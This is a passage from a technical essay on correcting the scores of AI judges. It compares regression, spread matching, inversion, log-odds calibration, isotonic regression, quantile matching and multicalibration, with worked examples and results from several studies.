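The judge halves every difference in quality, yet the best line for predicting quality from its scores has a slope of 1, which leaves their spread unchanged. Suppose the judge gives an output a 65, which is 10 points above the judge's mean. Half of the variance in the judge's scores is noise, so on average 5 of those 10 points come from noise. The other 5 reflect quality, and because the judge halves differences, they correspond to a 10-point difference in quality. The best guess is therefore 10 points above mean quality, or 70, which is the score plus 5.

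The balance depends on the amount of noise. The next table keeps the judge's response slope at 0.5 and changes only the noise.

| SD of judge noise | Slope of the regression correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

The regression correction nearly doubles the differences between scores when there is very little noise, but shrinks them by more than half when the noise has an SD of 10, even though the judge already compresses differences in quality. A low response slope alone therefore doesn't show that an auditor should stretch a judge's scores. For predicting the quality of single outputs, stretching helps only if the SD of the judge's scores, divided by the SD of quality, is smaller than the correlation between the scores and quality.

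In a sense, the regression correction leaves the compression unrepaired, because very good outputs remain underrated and very bad ones overrated. The judge's scores don't contain enough information to distinguish high-scoring outputs that are excellent from those that scored high by chance, so stretching the scores treats them all as excellent.

### Stated uncertainty needs its own factor

A linear correction that rescales the scores should rescale the judge's stated SD by the same factor. The judge states an SD of 3 for every score, which becomes 4.2 under spread matching and 6 under inversion.

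| | Regression | Spread matching | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated SD after the correction | 3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Typical error after the correction | 7.07 | 7.65 | 10 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 59% | 72% | 76% |
| Extra factor needed for 95% | 2.36 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Half-width of the repaired intervals | 13.9 | 15.0 | 19.6 |

All three lines leave the judge overconfident. Inversion has the largest errors but still has the best coverage, because it widens the intervals more than it increases the errors. An auditor who chose a line by coverage would therefore choose the one that predicts quality worst.

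No linear correction can raise coverage above 76% in this example. Inversion removes every error except the judge's noise, which has an SD of 5, but the judge states an SD of 3. Rescaling the scores multiplies both SDs by the same factor, so the stated SD remains three fifths of the actual one.

The repair needs a third number, separate from c and d. After the regression correction, this number is the factor of 2.36 from the previous section, which restores 95% coverage. Fitting a line to the scores alone doesn't give it.

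### Why stretching can raise agreement and error together

Researchers who try to undo compression often find that their judge agrees better with people and also makes larger errors. The explanation lies in how agreement statistics work. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, rewrote quadratically weighted kappa, the agreement statistic from the essay study, in a simpler form:

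kappa = 1 − (mean squared error) ÷ (variance of j + variance of q + (difference in means)²)

The second bracket is the squared error we would expect if we paired the judge's scores with the outputs at random. Kappa compares the judge's actual error with this chance error, and widening the scores increases the chance error. A correction can therefore increase the actual error and still raise kappa, if it increases the chance error by a larger proportion.

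| Correction in the running example | Typical error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.66 | 0.57 |
| Regression (add 5) | 7.07 | 0.67 |
| Spread matching | 7.65 | 0.71 |
| Inversion | 10 | 0.67 |

Regression and inversion have the same kappa, although one has a typical error of 7 points and the other 10. Vaughn and Justice prove that, ignoring rounding to whole scores, the linear prediction with the highest kappa is always the regression prediction stretched to the SD of the reference scores. Its kappa equals the correlation, which is why the highest kappa in the table is 0.71.

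Testing organisations have known about this conflict for some time. In *Impact of Categorization and Scaling on Classification Agreement and Prediction Accuracy Statistics*, written for ETS, the US organisation behind the TOEFL, Wang and Dorans (2021) analysed the case where scores are normally distributed. They found that rescaling predictions to match the mean and variability of their target raises kappa but makes the predictions less accurate. They recommend agreement statistics when two measures are meant to be interchangeable and accuracy statistics when one measure predicts the other. Haberman (2019), in *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy*, also stresses that the two kinds of statistics have different uses.

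*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) shows why someone might choose interchangeability. It describes an earlier ETS system that scored essays alongside a human rater on a business-school admission test. Attali and Burstein set the mean and SD of the system's scores to those of a single human rater, because regression would have produced less variable scores. They expected this to lower agreement somewhat, which fits measures such as the share of identical scores, but the wider spread raises quadratically weighted kappa. Their choice makes sense for a second rater, because if one of two raters gives scores that barely vary, the other determines most of the differences between candidates.

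### Undergraduate marks from three universities

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real data. In the study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments (133 from Cambridge, 456 from Manchester Metropolitan and 172 from Nottingham). Staff had already marked these for students' degrees on the UK's 100-point scale, where 70 or more is a First. The models saw no marked examples.

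The team set aside 153 assignments, used them to try 27 prompts on each model, and kept the prompt with the smallest error. They fitted the corrections on the same 153 assignments and tested everything on the other 608.

All three models marked too low on average, by 1.5 points for Gemini, 2.8 for GPT and 3.6 for Claude. They also compressed the scale. When the human mark rose by 10 points, a model's mark rose by only 2.5 to 3.

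| Human mark | Average error of the models |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Noise in the human marks exaggerates this pattern, but the study can't be used to estimate by how much because each assignment has only one human mark. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies of UK psychology marking in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If we treat those values as reliabilities, Claude's true slope is between about 0.32 and 0.64, compared with an apparent slope of 0.30. So Claude almost certainly compresses the scale, but perhaps only half as severely as the apparent slope implies.

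Prompting didn't help. Adding a warning that AI markers tend to avoid the extremes, with an instruction to use the full range, improved none of the models and made Claude's errors slightly larger. Repeating the marking wouldn't help much either, since the models gave nearly the same marks when the team ran them five times on 165 assignments. Averaging the three models' marks didn't remove the compression because the models made many of the same errors.

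The team then tried two corrections. The first shifted each model's marks by a constant, and the second rescaled them linearly to match the mean and spread of the human marks. The table gives the results for Claude, with error measured as the average absolute difference from the human mark.

| Correction of Claude's marks | Kappa | Average distance from human mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 7.39 |
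| Add 3.9 points | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Match mean and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Adding a constant improved both kappa and error for Claude. Matching the spread as well raised kappa by a further 0.032 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.057) but increased the error by 0.87 points (0.60 to 1.15), which left Claude slightly less accurate than with no correction. Both changes were larger for a weighted average of the three models, where matching the spread raised kappa by 0.043 and the error by 1.15 points. The constant reduced the errors of GPT and of the weighted average by about 0.37 points each. It made no reliable difference to Gemini, which had little bias to remove.

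Corsi and colleagues conclude that linear calibration can remove the offset but not the compression. That is true of the two corrections they tested, but they did not test the regression correction, which would have been the natural choice for accuracy. Their figures allow a rough estimate of its slope for the weighted average. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the stretch needed to match the human spread (k in the earlier formulas).

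| University | Stretch to match spread | Rank correlation | Estimated regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 2.11 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 1.91 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| Nottingham | 1.42 | 0.48 | 0.7 |

At Cambridge, the most accurate line would probably have stretched the marks, though less than spread matching did. At the other two universities, it would have compressed them further, because the models' marks varied too much given how weakly they correlated with the human marks. These estimates are uncertain because they use rank correlations in place of ordinary ones, and because the Cambridge stretch comes from just 27 assignments, none from the weakest degree class in the Cambridge sample. Still, they suggest that an auditor who sees compression at two universities shouldn't assume that the marks at both need stretching.

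The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and no linear correction could repair these ratings. Each model gave nearly the same number every time. Claude averaged 60 and answered exactly 62 in 56% of cases, while Gemini averaged 88 and GPT 77. Claude's confidence had no correlation with the size of its errors, and for the other two models, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. A correction could set the average confidence to the right level, but a university still couldn't use the ratings to decide which marks to check.

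### Practice essays: four ways to correct a judge

Sunkavalli ran a similar comparison on the Portuguese practice essays and added a more flexible method, quantile matching. This method replaces a judge's score at each percentile with the human score at the same percentile. The corrected scores have almost the same distribution as the human scores, whatever shape that distribution has.

The test wasn't part of the preregistered plan. Sunkavalli drew 100 essays at random, fitted each correction to them, and measured the error on 400 others, then repeated this 200 times. The errors in the table are averages over the 12 judges on the 1,000-point scale. The last two columns show wrong decisions as a share of all essays for one of the harshest judges, Amazon's Nova Lite, at a pass mark of 600, taking the human reference scores as correct.

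| Correction | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Quantile matching | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The constant accounted for most of the reduction in error, and estimating it took very few essays. The error was 167 points when Sunkavalli fitted the constant to 10 essays and 162 with 30. That drop is almost exactly what theory predicts. Estimating a constant from n essays multiplies the remaining squared error by 1 + 1/n, which adds 10% at 10 essays and 1% at 100.

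The line's further gain of 6 points is less certain, and Sunkavalli says that 100 essays aren't enough to distinguish the line's performance from the constant's. With enough data, a regression line can't do worse than a constant on essays of the same kind, because a constant is a line with its slope fixed at 1. But the slope has to be estimated, and a poor estimate can make the line do worse than the constant.

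Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of quantile matching to overfitting, meaning that it followed accidents in the 100 essays. The formulas for the three lines suggest another cause. The human scores have an SD of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them average 0.515. With unlimited data, we would then expect these errors:

- regression: 180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154
- spread matching: 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177

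The observed errors were 154 points for the line and 178 for quantile matching. So most of the difference probably comes from restoring the full human spread, and a larger audit set wouldn't remove that part. The observed errors also suggest that the line was a regression correction, although the paper calls it "linear equating", a term that testing experts usually use for spread matching. The error of 178 is barely better than the 180 that would result from giving every essay the average human score.

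Quantile matching produced the right number of passes, with 14% of essays wrongly passed and 14% wrongly failed. The constant and the line passed too many essays but made slightly fewer wrong decisions in total, 26% instead of 28%. Both error rates are far below the uncorrected 57%, but as Sunkavalli points out, neither is low enough to let the judge alone decide who passes.

The human reference scores for the Portuguese essays are of uncertain quality, which inflates all of these error rates. On one set of English essays scored by two trained raters, Sunkavalli treated the second rater's scores as correct and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. The uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first human rater wrongly failed 4%. Disagreement between human raters therefore explains very little of the uncorrected judges' error at a pass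 mark.

A constant also applies only to one version of a judge. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the scores for the same essays fell by 133 points on average. Fitting a separate constant to each version on 100 essays removed the false decline and left an error with an SD of 6.6 points.

### When one line is enough

The argument for a single line holds for some judges that state probabilities. Suppose a judge gives the probability that an answer is correct. When it states 0.9, 70% of the answers are correct, and when it states 0.5, 40% are. This judge is both too generous and too confident, and one line can correct both errors.

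The linear correction has to be applied to log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. They have no upper or lower limit, so any value the line produces converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

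| | Stated log-odds | Correct log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, which should be 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.5, which should be 0.4 | 0 | −0.41 |

The correct value rises by 1.25 while the stated one rises by 2.20, which gives a slope of 0.57. The intercept is the correct value at a stated log-odds of 0, or −0.41:

corrected log-odds = −0.41 + 0.57 × stated log-odds

The negative intercept corrects the generosity, and a slope below 1 corrects the overconfidence by pulling extreme probabilities toward the middle. A stated 0.99 becomes 0.90, a stated 0.7 becomes 0.52, and a stated 0.1 becomes 0.16. The correction also reverses the verdict when the stated probability is above 0.5 but below 0.67, because the corrected probability is then below 0.5.

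One linear correction is enough when the judge reports a probability, because a single number expresses both the judgment and its uncertainty, with no separate SD to correct. In a score of 72 with an SD of 3, the two numbers can be wrong independently, so correcting the score doesn't correct the SD. With probabilities, there is also no need to choose between regression and spread matching, since every outcome is either 0 or 1 and nobody wants to stretch the judge's probabilities until they vary as much as the outcomes do.

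The method still needs an audit set, and it assumes that the distortion is linear in log-odds. Two points aren't enough to test that assumption, because a line can be drawn through any two points. In the example, an auditor could check whether about 90% of answers are correct when the judge states 0.99.

David Cox published the model behind this correction in *Two further applications of a model for binary regression* (Cox, 1958), and software for checking calibration still reports a "Cox slope" and "Cox intercept". In 1999 John Platt used a similar curve to turn a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities, a method machine-learning researchers now call Platt scaling. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applies the correction to panels of AI judges. Li combines the judges' votes into one probability, then uses logistic regression on labelled examples to find the slope and intercept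 that make the known outcomes most likely.

Data from a real judge show how much error a linear correction can leave. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that the first answer was better in each of 490 pairs, and sorted its replies into five groups. The last column shows the values that a line through these groups would give. The line weights the groups equally because the paper's summary does.

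| Average stated probability | How often the first answer was better | After a line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The line has a slope of about 0.70 and reduces the average gap from 12 percentage points to 9. It fixes the most confident group but can't fix the middle groups, where the first answer was better less often when the stated probability was 0.69 than when it was 0.43. Some of that reversal may be chance, because with only 490 pairs in total, each group is small.

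The internal probabilities that the same judge assigned to the words of its verdict were far more overconfident. In the group where they averaged 0.98, the first answer was better only 61% of the time. A line through the five groups has a slope of about 0.14, so nearly all of the corrected probabilities would lie between 0.33 and 0.57. They would be better calibrated than the originals but of little use for deciding which verdicts to trust.

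A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't prove that a judge is calibrated. calzone's *COX calibration analysis*, the manual of a calibration package, warns that a model can be overconfident at the extremes and underconfident in between and still get those values, because the errors offset each other in the fit. Curved corrections can handle such cases, but they need more parameters. Li uses one with a third parameter, which allows different corrections near 0 and near 1. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes a more flexible alternative, isotonic regression, which assumes only that the correct probability never falls as the stated one rises. The paper notes that the results of isotonic regression vary more from sample to sample.

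Borrowing a slope from another study can make forecasts worse. Some researchers have found that language models' forecasts of events are too close to 0.5, and have corrected this with a fixed slope of √3, or about 1.73, which turns a forecast of 0.7 into 0.81. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same slope to a different set of AI forecasts, and their Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.152 to 0.154. The correction also made the forecasts less consistent with one another, raising the squared error by 61% on a check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

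## When the error is curved or differs between groups

A linear correction applies the same multiplier and constant to every output, and a single factor for stated uncertainty widens every interval in the same proportion. Even together, they can't correct an error that curves near the ends of the scale or depends on the kind of output, or account for noise that is larger for some outputs than others.

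Unequal noise is easy to miss because the scores can still be right on average. Suppose a judge's errors have an SD of 4 on short answers and 8 on long ones, with equal numbers of each. The pooled SD is 6.3, so an auditor would set 95% intervals of plus or minus 12.4 points. These contain the true quality 94% of the time overall, close to the intended 95%, but 99.8% of the time for short answers and only 88% for long ones.

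### Opposite biases that cancel

Suppose a judge adds exactly 6 points to every short essay and subtracts 6 from every long one. Half of the essays are short, and quality has an SD of 10 within each group.

| | Short essays | Long essays | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Judge's mean score | 56 | 64 | 60 |
| Bias | +6 | −6 | 0 |

An audit of all the essays together would show no directional bias, but it would show what looks like compression, because the judge's score rises by only 0.7 points per point of quality across the whole set, although it rises by exactly one point within each group. The best single linear correction stretches the scores by a factor of 1.21 and reduces the typical error only from 6 points to 5.6. Shifting each group's scores by its own constant removes the error completely.

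*Close in Order, Off in Scale* reports a similar pattern in 18 open-weight models that scored 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Kimi K2.6 had an overall bias of −0.01 despite its errors at both ends of the scale.

The paper tests a correction that uses essay length as well as the judges' scores. It takes the average score from the three best models, adds a term for the logarithm of the word count, and then learns five cut-points that turn the result into a whole-number score. For example, all three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. The formula raised this to 3.68, which the cut-points turned into a 4. The human graders had given the essay a 5. With 100 labelled essays, quadratically weighted kappa reached 0.758, compared with 0.621 for the same three models with cut-points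 but no length term.

It isn't clear that this makes the judges better. Length alone reached 0.688, so the graders' scores depended heavily on length, and the paper suggests that models whose scores depend less on it may be closer to what the rubric asks for. If so, correcting for length would make the judge copy the graders' reliance on it. The direction of the error also varies between settings. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds length to its correction because judges often reward long answers regardless of quality.

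### A line against a flexible curve

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear correction with one that can fit a curve. The linear correction is Bayesian. It starts from a weak assumption that the judge needs no correction and produces a range of plausible values for the intercept, slope and noise. The flexible correction is a small neural network that moves each score to its corrected value in many small steps and can learn almost any smooth curve.

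The judge in this experiment was synthetic. Morandi took 1,700 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5, treated GPT-4's scores as the reference, and calculated the judge's scores from them with a formula. The formula makes the judge too harsh, gives some wordy answers a bonus, and adds noise that grows toward the ends of the scale. It is also curved. Leaving aside the bonus, the judge's average score rises by 1.14 points between reference scores of 3 and 4 but by 0.94 points between 4 and 5. The experiment can therefore show how well each method recovers a known curve, but not whether real judges have one.

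The next table gives the results on 200 test answers. Mismatch measures how far the distribution of corrected scores is from the distribution of reference scores, and it is 0 when the two are identical.

| Correction | Labels | Average error | Correlation | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
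| Neural map | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural map | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The linear correction halved the average error with 100 labels and then stopped improving. Part of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the intercept and slope, which adds about 2/n to the squared error when there are n labels. That is 2% at 100 labels and 0.1% at 1,500, so more labels could barely reduce the error. The rest is error that even the best possible line would have, including the gap between that line and the judge's true curve, and more labels don't reduce it. Morandi repeated the linear correction 50 times with new random draws and got average errors of 0.387 and 0.384, so the plateau wasn't due to chance in a single run.

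With 1,500 labels, 15 times as many as the line needed, the neural map's error was 11% lower than the line's. That is a modest gain, and the map was run only once at each label count.

Morandi recommends the line when there are about 100 labels, partly because it matched the reference distribution better (a mismatch of 0.031, against 0.058 for the neural map). This advantage may be luck, because the line's mismatch with 100 labels averaged 0.060 over the 50 repeats, about the same as the neural map's single result. The neural map's average error was already slightly lower than the line's at 100 labels.

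Neither method handled the unequal noise well. The judge's noise had an SD of 0.30 in the middle of the scale and 0.66 at the ends, but the line uses a single estimated SD for all outputs, so its intervals are too wide in the middle and too narrow at the ends. With 1,500 labels, the neural map's uncertainty estimate averaged 0.022, while its average error was 0.320. This estimate mostly reflects uncertainty about where the curve lies and leaves out the judge's noise. Morandi suggests using it only to choose which outputs a person should check first.

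### Isotonic regression and quantile matching

Isotonic regression is one simpler way to fit a curve. It assumes only that a higher score from the judge never means lower expected quality.

1. Sort the audited outputs by the judge's score and write down their reference scores in that order.
2. Wherever a reference score is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average.
3. Keep merging neighbouring values until the sequence never falls.
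4. Give each new output the value that belongs to its judge's score.

If several outputs have the same judge's score, the procedure starts from the average of their reference scores.

Quantile matching ignores which reference score belongs to which output.

1. Sort the judge's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Sort the reference scores separately.
3. Pair the two lists in order, lowest with lowest and highest with highest.
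4. Give each new output the reference score paired with its judge's score.

Here are both methods on the five scored outputs from the first section, now in the order of the judge's scores.

| Output | Judge's score | Reference score | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

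Isotonic regression averages the 4 and the 2, then the 10 and the 8. Its largest error on these outputs is one point, but its values were fitted to them and it would do worse on new ones. Quantile matching reproduces the distribution of the reference scores exactly but is off by two points on four of the five outputs.

Isotonic regression is the curved version of the regression correction, and quantile matching is the curved version of spread matching. The choice between them is the same as between the straight-line versions. Isotonic regression predicts individual scores better, while quantile matching gives the scores a realistic spread.

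Isotonic regression also makes the average corrected score on the audit set equal the average reference score (both are 6 in the table). But the spread can still be wrong. When Lyu and Thompson applied isotonic regression to their judges of workplace tasks, it reduced nearly every bias to 0.003 points or less. The share of responses at or above the pass mark was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points.

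A maximum score can narrow the spread further. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression with 300 expert scores to correct three overly strict AI judges. The correction raised the judges' average to match the experts', but it also brought the scores closer together because none could exceed 5.

### A benchmark of 17 corrections

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, November 2026) compared 17 corrections on five datasets of human ratings from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The team held back 30% of each dataset for testing.

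The table gives median results for three of the corrections. We calculated the first row from the improvements reported in the paper. The distribution distance is the average gap between the corrected scores and the human scores after each set is sorted and the two are paired in order.

| Correction | Average error | Distribution distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
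| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching came first overall. But the corrections did not improve the judges' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, as the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. A curve that only rises can't reorder outputs, and the methods that could didn't improve the ranking either.

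This success seems to contradict Sunkavalli's essay audit, where quantile matching had a larger error than a linear fit. The choice of metric explains much of the difference. By design, quantile matching minimises the distribution distance on the audit set, so a benchmark that includes this measure favours it. Sunkavalli measured only squared error, which penalises the large misses that a wide spread produces. The strength of the judges can't explain the difference, since their correlations with human scores were about 0.5 in both studies.

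Quantile matching also had a slightly lower average error than the line in the benchmark, probably because the ratings were whole numbers. Suppose 70% of the outputs with a certain judge's score deserve a 5 and 30% deserve a 4. Isotonic regression predicts 4.7, which is off by 0.42 on average, while a prediction of 5 is off by only 0.30. If we square the errors, 4.7 has the lower average, 0.21 compared with 0.30. Quantile matching predicts whole ratings, so it benefits when errors aren't squared. This would also explain why isotonic regression had the most exact matches in the table but the largest average error of the three corrections.

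Sample size probably matters less. Sunkavalli fitted each correction to 100 essays, while the benchmark's datasets allowed roughly 600 to 1,700 labels per correction. But on one dataset, quantile matching came within 5% of the benchmark's reference error when fitted to about 1% of the labels. On a five-point scale, it only has to estimate four boundaries. Sunkavalli's 1,000-point scale has many more levels to estimate, so 100 essays give a less precise fit.

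The benchmark may also have accidentally favoured quantile matching. Its results for methods that learn from one label at a time appear to come from the point where each did best on the test data. Subasic and colleagues fitted isotonic regression only once, so there was no best point to pick. They report that quantile matching still led after both methods had seen all the labels, but its lead in average error is too small for me to choose a method on that basis.

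None of the corrections worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which every task has its own rubric. A judge may be harsh under one rubric and generous under another, and a single curve can only average over these differences.

### Many groups at once

Multicalibration requires a judge's stated probabilities to be right on average within each group, at each level of confidence, even when the groups overlap. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 200 comparisons, and people prefer it in 140 of them, so the judge is calibrated overall. But if people choose the first answer in 55 of the 100 comparisons where it is longer and 85 of the 100 where it is shorter, the judge overrates long answers. Multicalibration would change its probabilities to 55% when the first answer is longer and 85% when it is shorter.

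Groups can overlap. For example, the first answer might be longer and also come from the judge's own model family. The correction then has to be gradual, because a change that fixes one group can make the predictions for another worse. The usual algorithm finds a group and confidence level where the average prediction is clearly wrong, shifts those predictions, and repeats. Each substantial shift reduces the squared error, so the process eventually stops.

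*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to AI judges with a method called CaLLM. Muse-Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, stated its confidence that the first of two answers was better. CaLLM combined this confidence with a numerical summary of how the answers differed. An algorithm searched the data for groups where the confidence was wrong, without anyone having to name the groups in advance.

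The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets, with 709 to 73,900 comparisons each, and measured three known biases, which favour an answer because of its position, length or model family. The median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The best results from rival methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Several of those methods use no human labels, so the comparison is uneven, but CaLLM also beat corrections that use human labels and treat all comparisons alike.

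CaLLM raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Corrections don't usually raise accuracy, but CaLLM uses information about the answers themselves, so it can change which answer wins. With tens of thousands of labels, it may be learning some of what people prefer as well as how the judge goes wrong.

When CaLLM also received group labels for position, length and family, the calibration error for length fell by another 32% on average. The amount of data mattered more. For position, the error was 2.6 points on the largest dataset but 12.5 on the smallest, even with these labels. Some of the 12.5 points is due to chance, because a small test set makes any judge look miscalibrated in some group. The paper's guarantee also weakens as groups become rarer.

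### The same answer in 23 languages

An auditor might not think to check whether an evaluator's error differs between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four were prompted judges, and the other four were reward models, which output a score directly and are mostly used to train other models.

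Averaged over the four prompted judges, the same answers scored 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models tended to score answers higher in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81). They usually still preferred the better of two answers, so a ranking test would not have revealed the problem. But with a single cutoff for all languages, pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, tested separately, had gaps of 14 and 20 points.

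Researchers can use translated answers to measure these differences between languages without human scores, since the content is the same. This doesn't show in which language the judge is right, so they still need a human reference to set the overall level.

*MM-Eval* (2024) found that judges' scores drift toward the middle in languages with less data, so bad answers score too high and good answers too low. A stronger drift in some languages could make judges look generous toward those languages in Zhou and colleagues' analysis, which used only the scores of the worse answer in each pair. Good answers in the same languages might be losing points.

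A separate constant for each language reduced the gap in pass rates by 60.9% on average. Part of the remaining gap came from differences in spread, which a constant can't change. The correction also depends on identifying the language, which creates a loophole. When the team wrapped Hindi content in English text, a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Applying one reward model's English cutoff to this content raised the share that passed from 50% to 75%.

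### What flexibility costs in labels

With n labels, each extra number that a correction estimates increases the remaining squared error by a fraction of roughly 1/n. At 100 labels, estimating a separate constant for each of 23 languages adds about 23%, because each constant rests on only about four labels.

An extra parameter in a correction is worth estimating only if it removes more error than it adds. The average scores of Zhou and colleagues' prompted judges vary between languages with an SD of about 0.12 points. If a judge's other errors had an SD of 0.8, a developer would need about 1,000 human labels before separate constants for each language reduced the error on individual outputs. The developer might still want to use them sooner, because the error puts everyone who uses a particular language at the same disadvantage.

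Partial pooling makes better use of a few labels by pulling each group's estimate toward the overall average. Morandi describes this for judges that use several rubrics, although the experiment has only one. The weight on a group's own average is

weight = variance of bias between groups ÷ (variance of bias between groups + variance of single errors ÷ labels in the group)

Suppose bias varies between groups with an SD of 4, individual errors within a group have an SD of 8, and a group has four labels. The weight on the group's own average error is 16 ÷ (16 + 64 ÷ 4), or one half, and the overall average gets the other half. If the group's average error is −10 and the overall average is −2, the estimated bias for the group is −6.

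A correction that is too flexible can make a judge worse than no correction. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, fitting five cut-points to a single model's scores with 100 labelled essays lowered kappa from 0.575 to 0.538. It took 400 essays for the corrected scores to beat the uncorrected ones, with kappa rising to 0.601. Li found that isotonic regression memorised the labelled examples when a panel of judges produced only a few distinct probabilities, and recommends the two-number correction in log-odds when labels are scarce.

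An auditor may not know in advance how flexible a correction the labels will support. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends fitting a short list of corrections to one part of the labels and choosing among them with the rest. The labels set aside for choosing can't be used for fitting, which is another reason to keep the list short.

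## Correcting an average or a pass rate

Suppose developers audit the running example's judge on a system whose outputs have a mean quality of 60, then use it on a new system whose true mean quality is 70. The judge still scores j = 25 + 0.5q + e, so the new system's mean score is 60. The three linear corrections, fitted to the old system, give different estimates of the new system's mean quality from that score.

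| Correction | Estimated mean quality |
|---|---|
| Regression | 65 |
| Spread matching | 67.1 |
| Inversion | 70 |

Regression has the smallest error on single outputs, yet here it has the largest.

### Why an average needs a different line

A single output of the old system that scores 60 is 5 points above the judge's mean, but on average half of that difference is noise, so the best guess at its quality is 65. When a thousand outputs average 60, the noise almost completely cancels out, and all 5 points reflect quality. Because the judge halves differences in quality, those 5 points correspond to 10 points of quality, and the best guess at the outputs' average quality is 70.

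The right correction also depends on how the group was formed. A thousand of the old system's outputs that each scored exactly 60 have an average score of 60, but their average quality is only 65. Choosing outputs by their score favours those whose scores were raised by noise, so the noise doesn't cancel. Regression is right for groups chosen by the judge's score, and inversion is right for groups formed without looking at it, such as all the outputs of a new system.

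Inversion needs an accurate slope. With an audit of 100 outputs, the estimate of this judge's slope of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06 after correcting for human noise. The slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, which puts the new system's mean quality between 68 and 73 before counting other errors. Inversion also assumes that the judge responds to the new system's outputs as it does to the old system's, which an audit of the old system can't confirm.

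### Pass rates from imperfect verdicts

The same logic gives a correction for pass or fail verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity), so it passes the other 30% of bad outputs by mistake. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's raw pass rate p is

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

A raw rate of 60% therefore means a true rate of (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 50%. The general formula is

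θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for AI judges.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is an inversion line. It solves the response line p = 0.3 + 0.6θ for θ, where p is the pass rate the judge reports and θ is the true pass rate. This judge is compressed, so its bias depends on the true pass rate. It reports 36% for a system with a true rate of 10% and 84% for one with a true rate of 90%, and it is correct only when the true rate is 75%.

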